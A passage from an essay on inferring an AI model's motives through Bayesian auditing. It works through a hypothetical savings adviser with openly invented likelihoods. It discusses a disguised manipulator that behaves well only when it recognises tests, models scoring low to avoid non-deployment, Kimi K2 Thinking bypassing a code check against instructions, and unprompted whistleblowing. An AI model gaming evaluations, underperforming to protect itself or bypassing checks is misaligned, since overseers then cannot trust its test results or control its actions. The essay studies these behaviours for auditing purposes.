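*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models how people judge one another's motives with the same kind of calculation. In the adviser's case, it is hard to know how likely each result is under each motive. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Would this change your answer?* that many areas of AI safety lack varied, realistic data on what causes models' behaviour. The likelihoods below are therefore invented. Each cell gives the likelihood of the result under that version of the adviser, then the probability of that version after the auditor has seen the result.

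| Result | Serving | Flattering | Manipulating | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after the edit to G | 0.493 | 0.370 | 0.123 | 0.014 |
| Follows mistaken savers' goals | 0.9 → 0.899 | 0.1 → 0.075 | 0.1 → 0.025 | 0.05 → 0.001 |
| Follows the goal when only the fund pays | 0.9 → 0.915 | 0.9 → 0.076 | 0.3 → 0.008 | 0.05 → under 0.001 |
| Sends fact sheet only when the saver's need is secure | 0.5 → 0.982 | 0.1 → 0.016 | 0.1 → 0.002 | 0.05 → under 0.001 |
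| Still follows the goal without ratings | 0.9 → 0.993 | 0.3 → 0.006 | 0.9 → 0.002 | 0.05 → under 0.001 |

The motive to serve gets only 0.5 in the guarantee test because an adviser that wants to serve savers may still not believe the broker's promise. The motive to flatter gets 0.3 in the last test because an adviser might care about approval that nobody records.

As in the calculation for the edit to G, the auditor multiplies each probability by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of the products. Each row starts with the resulting probabilities from the row above.

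The commission test barely changes the probability of serving, because it can't separate serving from flattering, but it cuts the probability of manipulating to a third. Over all four tests, the odds of serving against flattering grow by a factor of

(0.9/0.1) × (0.9/0.9) × (0.5/0.1) × (0.9/0.3) = 9 × 1 × 5 × 3 = 135

The factor against manipulating is also 135, but comes from a different combination of tests. These factors depend heavily on the invented likelihoods. If each of the three informative tests favoured serving over flattering by only 2 to 1, the combined factor would be 8, and the odds would rise from 4:3 to about 11:1.

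A habit that follows the goal would do much better than the table's fixed habit, because it would match the serving adviser in every test except the guarantee, where it would go on recommending. If the odds of serving against such a habit started at 4:1, a clear result in the guarantee test would raise them to 40:1, using the same likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.05. Without that result, they would stay at 4:1 however well the adviser did in the other tests.

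Researchers could replace some of the invented figures by running the tests on models whose motives they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) takes a step in this direction by evaluating auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. But researchers who train a model to defer to users would still not know its motive, because it might defer out of habit.

### If the adviser follows the goal only while savers can rate it

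Suppose the first three results are the same, but the adviser stops following savers' goals when the auditor removes the ratings. If this result has a probability of 0.6 for a flattering adviser and 0.05 for each of the others, the probability that the adviser is serving savers falls from 0.982 to 0.832, and the probability that it is flattering them rises from 0.016 to 0.166. The odds of serving against flattering fall from 60:1 to 5:1.

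The four results together don't fit any row of the table of predictions. An adviser that serves its users shouldn't need ratings, and one that flatters them should have recommended the share fund to cautious savers who believed in it. On the invented likelihoods, a serving adviser would produce this combination about 2 percent of the time and a flattering one about 0.5 percent. Because the results are so unlikely under every hypothesis considered, the auditor should suspect that the right one is missing, and it would be a mistake to report an 83 percent chance that the adviser serves its users.

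*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at what drives animals. There is no comparable list for language models. One possible motive here is that the adviser wants good ratings from people who know which product was right, perhaps because experts rated its advice in training. An adviser with this motive would recommend the deposit to a mistaken saver, but would stop trying to give good advice when nobody was rating it.

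Suppose the auditor adds this candidate with a weight of 0.05, on the scale where serving had 0.40 before the edit to G. If its likelihoods for the edit and the four tests are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, the final probabilities are 0.67 for serving, 0.20 for seeking expert approval and 0.13 for flattering savers. The auditor would next bring the ratings back and tell the adviser in some conversations that the saver will rate it and in others that an expert will.

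The adviser may also have several motives at once, which the calculation doesn't allow for. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to surveil and target a population. The model disclosed its concerns or otherwise blew the whistle in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethical content cut this to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several possible reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but produced a notable drop once several other reasons were gone. An auditor who changes one thing at a time could miss a commission motive that shows only when approval is also removed.

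### When the adviser recognises all the tests

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the test results are independent given the adviser's motive. This assumption fails if the adviser recognises the whole audit. The auditor can allow for this by adding the hypothesis that the adviser is a disguised manipulator, which recognises all four tests and behaves in each exactly as a serving adviser would.

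In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that no behavioural test can distinguish two systems that act identically throughout the test and differently elsewhere. More data from the same kind of test doesn't help. To demonstrate this, he trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when it only implied one.

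Suppose 0.05 of the 0.123 for manipulating belongs to the disguised manipulator. After the four original results, the probabilities are as follows.

| Version | Without the disguised manipulator | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 0.993 | 0.902 |
| Flattering | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Openly manipulating | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Disguised manipulator | – | 0.092 |

The audit has nearly eliminated the versions it can detect, so the disguised manipulator's share of the probability has almost doubled. The ratio of its probability to that of serving is the same as at the start. Further tests that the disguised manipulator recognises could raise the probability of serving to at most 0.908, which is 0.493 ÷ (0.493 + 0.05).

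A single test that a disguised manipulator fails to recognise would provide stronger evidence. If the auditor repeated the commission test by changing one sentence in real conversations, the disguised manipulator would follow a cautious saver's goal with probability 0.3, like any other manipulator. If the adviser followed the goal again, the probability that its motive is to serve the user would rise to 0.96.

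Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in real use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of responses. I measures how much the system can learn about which setting it is in from what it sees, assuming both are equally likely beforehand. It ranges from 0 to about 0.69, at which point the system can be certain which setting it is in. The auditor would have to reduce I to 0.005 to guarantee that the adviser's recommendation rates differ by no more than 10 percentage points between the settings. This means making the tests almost indistinguishable from real conversations.

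Running four different tests is still usually better than running one test four times, though philosophers have found exceptions. In a model by Hartmann and Bovens (2001), a hypothesis can gain more support from repeated results with one unreliable instrument than from results with several independent ones. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, traces this partly to the model's assumption that an unreliable source gives random answers, so that a consistent record suggests the source is reliable. If unreliable sources are instead biased in one direction, varied evidence regains its advantage, although more independence doesn't always mean more support. A disguised manipulator biases a test every time towards the conclusion that it serves the user, so its consistent record doesn't suggest that the test is reliable.

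How much probability to assign to the disguised manipulator depends on the tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that models may inevitably suspect a test when the task is one nobody would yet give them. Savings advice is an ordinary task, so only the guarantee test is likely to have this problem. A model that notices a situation is artificial is also less of a concern than one that knows what the auditor is measuring and adjusts to it. In Singh and colleagues' email experiment, Kimi sometimes remarked that it might be in a test, but it blew the whistle at nearly the same rate whether or not it said this.

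### What the auditor may write

Forensic scientists separate the strength of the evidence from the probability of the conclusion. According to a summary of European guidelines published by NIST, the American standards institute, experts should assess how strongly their findings support one proposition over another, and not give an opinion on the propositions themselves. *Communicating uncertainty*, from the forensic research centre LRCFS in Dundee, gives the example of fibres that support an activity having happened in the living room 50 times more than in the bedroom. If measured likelihoods supported the figure, the auditor could likewise write that the four results favour serving over flattering by a factor of 135. Readers with different priors could then draw their own conclusions. If the likelihoods are invented, the auditor should describe the support in words.

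The auditor should also state how good the evidence is. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does this with a separate confidence rating. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017) bases that rating on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour leads to, and why the behaviour happens. They want researchers to weaken claims about intent that lack evidence of why the behaviour happens. The edit to G provides such evidence for the narrow claim that G affects the recommendation. A claim about motive also requires the adviser to behave as the motive predicts when the incentives change. Even all four tests wouldn't show that savers end up better off, which requires following what happens to real people.

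| Evidence | What the auditor may write |
|---|---|
| Successful edit to G | The adviser uses its estimate of a saver's goal to choose a product. This does not show whether it is serving, flattering or manipulating savers. |
| The edit and the test with mistaken savers | When savers were wrong about which product fitted them, the adviser followed their goals. This supports serving over flattering. The audit did not test whether the adviser would still do so if one product paid more. |
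| The edit and all four tests, each with the result a serving adviser predicts | In short English conversations about deposits and share funds, at the commissions tested, the results support serving over flattering and manipulating. They do not rule out an adviser that recognised the tests, or a habit that imitates serving. The audit did not cover pensions, long conversations or larger commissions. |
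| The same, except that the adviser stopped following goals without ratings | Being rated affects whether the adviser follows savers' goals. The results do not support an unqualified claim that it is motivated to serve them. |

One more test can overturn a plausible interpretation of a model's behaviour. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya told models that those scoring above 50 percent on arithmetic questions would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 percent or less in 60.5 percent of runs and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6 percent, as if they were underperforming to protect themselves. When the researchers made it clearer that the user wanted a proper attempt, the rates fell to 4.2 percent and zero, respectively. They concluded that confusion fully explained the behaviour. That conclusion may be too strong, because they tried only a few clarifications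 of the instructions, and others might have left some of the behaviour in place.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reaches a suitably cautious conclusion about why Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a check on its code. The model had to commit a small code change, but existing errors blocked it. In 13 percent of runs, it bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as we would expect if it was reluctant to do the work. The investigators then let it choose how widely a reviewer would look. If it was hiding the bypass, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after bypassing the check than after fixing the errors, but it did not. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They said they could easily be wrong, because the model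 might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

Sometimes the auditor shouldn't give a verdict. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.
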